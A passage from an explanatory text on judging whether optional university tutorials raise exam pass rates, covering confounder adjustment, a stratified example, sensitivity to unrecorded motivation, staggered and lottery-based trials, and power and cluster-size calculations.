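|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Affects attendance and the exam | Adjust for it, using an entry test |
| Paid work | Affects attendance and the exam | Adjust for it, if the university records it |
| Homework 1 | Comes before the tutorials and may prompt students to attend | Adjust for it |
| Week-5 quiz | A mediator between tutorials and the exam | Leave it out |
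| Withdrawal before the exam | Tutorials may affect it | Keep these students in the data and count them as not passing |

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose preparation is the only confounder that the university recorded. Last year's results were:

| Preparation | Students who attended | Pass rate | Students who did not | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 85% | 130 | 80% |
| Weak | 20 | 55% | 170 | 50% |
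| All | 100 | 79% | 300 | 63% |

Overall, attenders did 16 points better. Among students with similar preparation, they did only 5 points better, so most of the gap arose because better-prepared students were more likely to attend. The 5-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 17 points. With many recorded confounders, the team could adjust for them using double machine learning.

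The team then checks how easily an unrecorded confounder could explain the result. Suppose motivation raises a student's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. If 60% of attenders were motivated, compared with 35% of other students with the same preparation, motivation alone would produce a gap of 5 points (0.20 × 25). Teachers might find such a difference in motivation plausible for an optional tutorial. The team can also compare the two groups' results in a course they finished before the tutorials began, since the tutorials could not have caused a gap there.

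The evidence at this point justifies a trial but not a permanent change. The team could run the trial by introducing the tutorials in stages. If the department teaches the course in several sections, it could draw lots to decide which sections start tutorials in the autumn and which in the spring, then compare the two groups' autumn pass rates. If it also used the spring results, it would have to allow for anything else that changed between terms.

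Staggering the start within one term would let the team answer a narrower question. If half the students began in week 2 and the rest in week 7, the team could compare the two groups' quiz marks in week 6, but by the exam both groups would have had tutorials.

The team should compare all the students it invited, whether or not they attended, with all those it did not invite. Comparing only attenders would make motivation a confounder again. If 60% of invited students attend, a 5-point rise for the whole invited group requires a rise of about 8 points among attenders. Before it sees the results, the team should also set the exam's pass mark and decide what result would justify keeping the tutorials.

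### How many students a trial needs

A trial has 80% power if it would detect an effect of the expected size four times out of five. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of students needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the pass rates without and with the change. For a rise from 67% to 72%, this gives about 1,330 students per group, or 2,660 in total. The course would need almost seven years to teach that many. With one year's 400 students, it would have only about a 19% chance of detecting the improvement.

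Assigning whole classes requires more students, because classmates share a teacher and tend to have similar results. The required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the class size and *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that lies between classes. With classes of 30 and a *ρ* of 0.05, the factor is 2.45. Each group would then need about 3,250 students, in roughly 110 classes.

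The team can run a smaller trial by including only students it would invite. Suppose it plans to invite the 40% with the lowest homework scores, 45% of whom normally pass. If they receive all the benefit, a 5-point rise in the pass rate across the course is a 12.5-point rise among them. Detecting that would take about 250 students per group. The predictive model is useful here even if homework has no effect, because it identifies the students for whom the trial can be most informative.

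### What a small course can do

A trial that split a course of 75 students in half could reliably detect only a very large improvement, such as a rise in the pass rate from 67% to 92%. If the result were not statistically significant, the team would learn little about whether the tutorials helped. The team has better options than running such a trial and treating an unclear result as failure.

A course can pool its students with those in other courses. Eighteen courses of 150 students would provide the 2,700 needed to detect a 5-point rise. Each course should assign its own students by lottery, so that differences between courses do not distort the comparison. The courses must offer similar support, and even then it may help students in programming but not in physics, a difference that the average effect would not show.

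The team can also measure an outcome closer to the tutorials, such as marks on a week-5 quiz. Marks contain more information than a pass or fail, and an early effect may be larger than the final one. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 175 students per group. If Homework 1 marks correlate at 0.7 with quiz marks, adjusting for them reduces that number to about 90. But an early gain in marks may fade, as it did in the preschool mathematics trial. The quiz should test skills that the exam requires, and tutors should not rehearse its questions with students.

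If the course has more eligible students than tutorial places, it can allocate the places by lottery every year. With 20 places and 40 eligible students a year, after five years it would have 100 students who were offered tutorials and 100 who weren't. That is enough to detect a rise in the pass rate from 45% to about 65%, if the tutorials stay much the same.

The team may not need a trial before making a small, reversible change. For example, it could open an existing help session a week earlier, ask students whether the session took time from their other work, and set a date to decide whether to continue. Replacing a quarter of the lectures with tutorials would affect every student and be harder to undo, so the team for a small course should wait for evidence from several courses before doing this.
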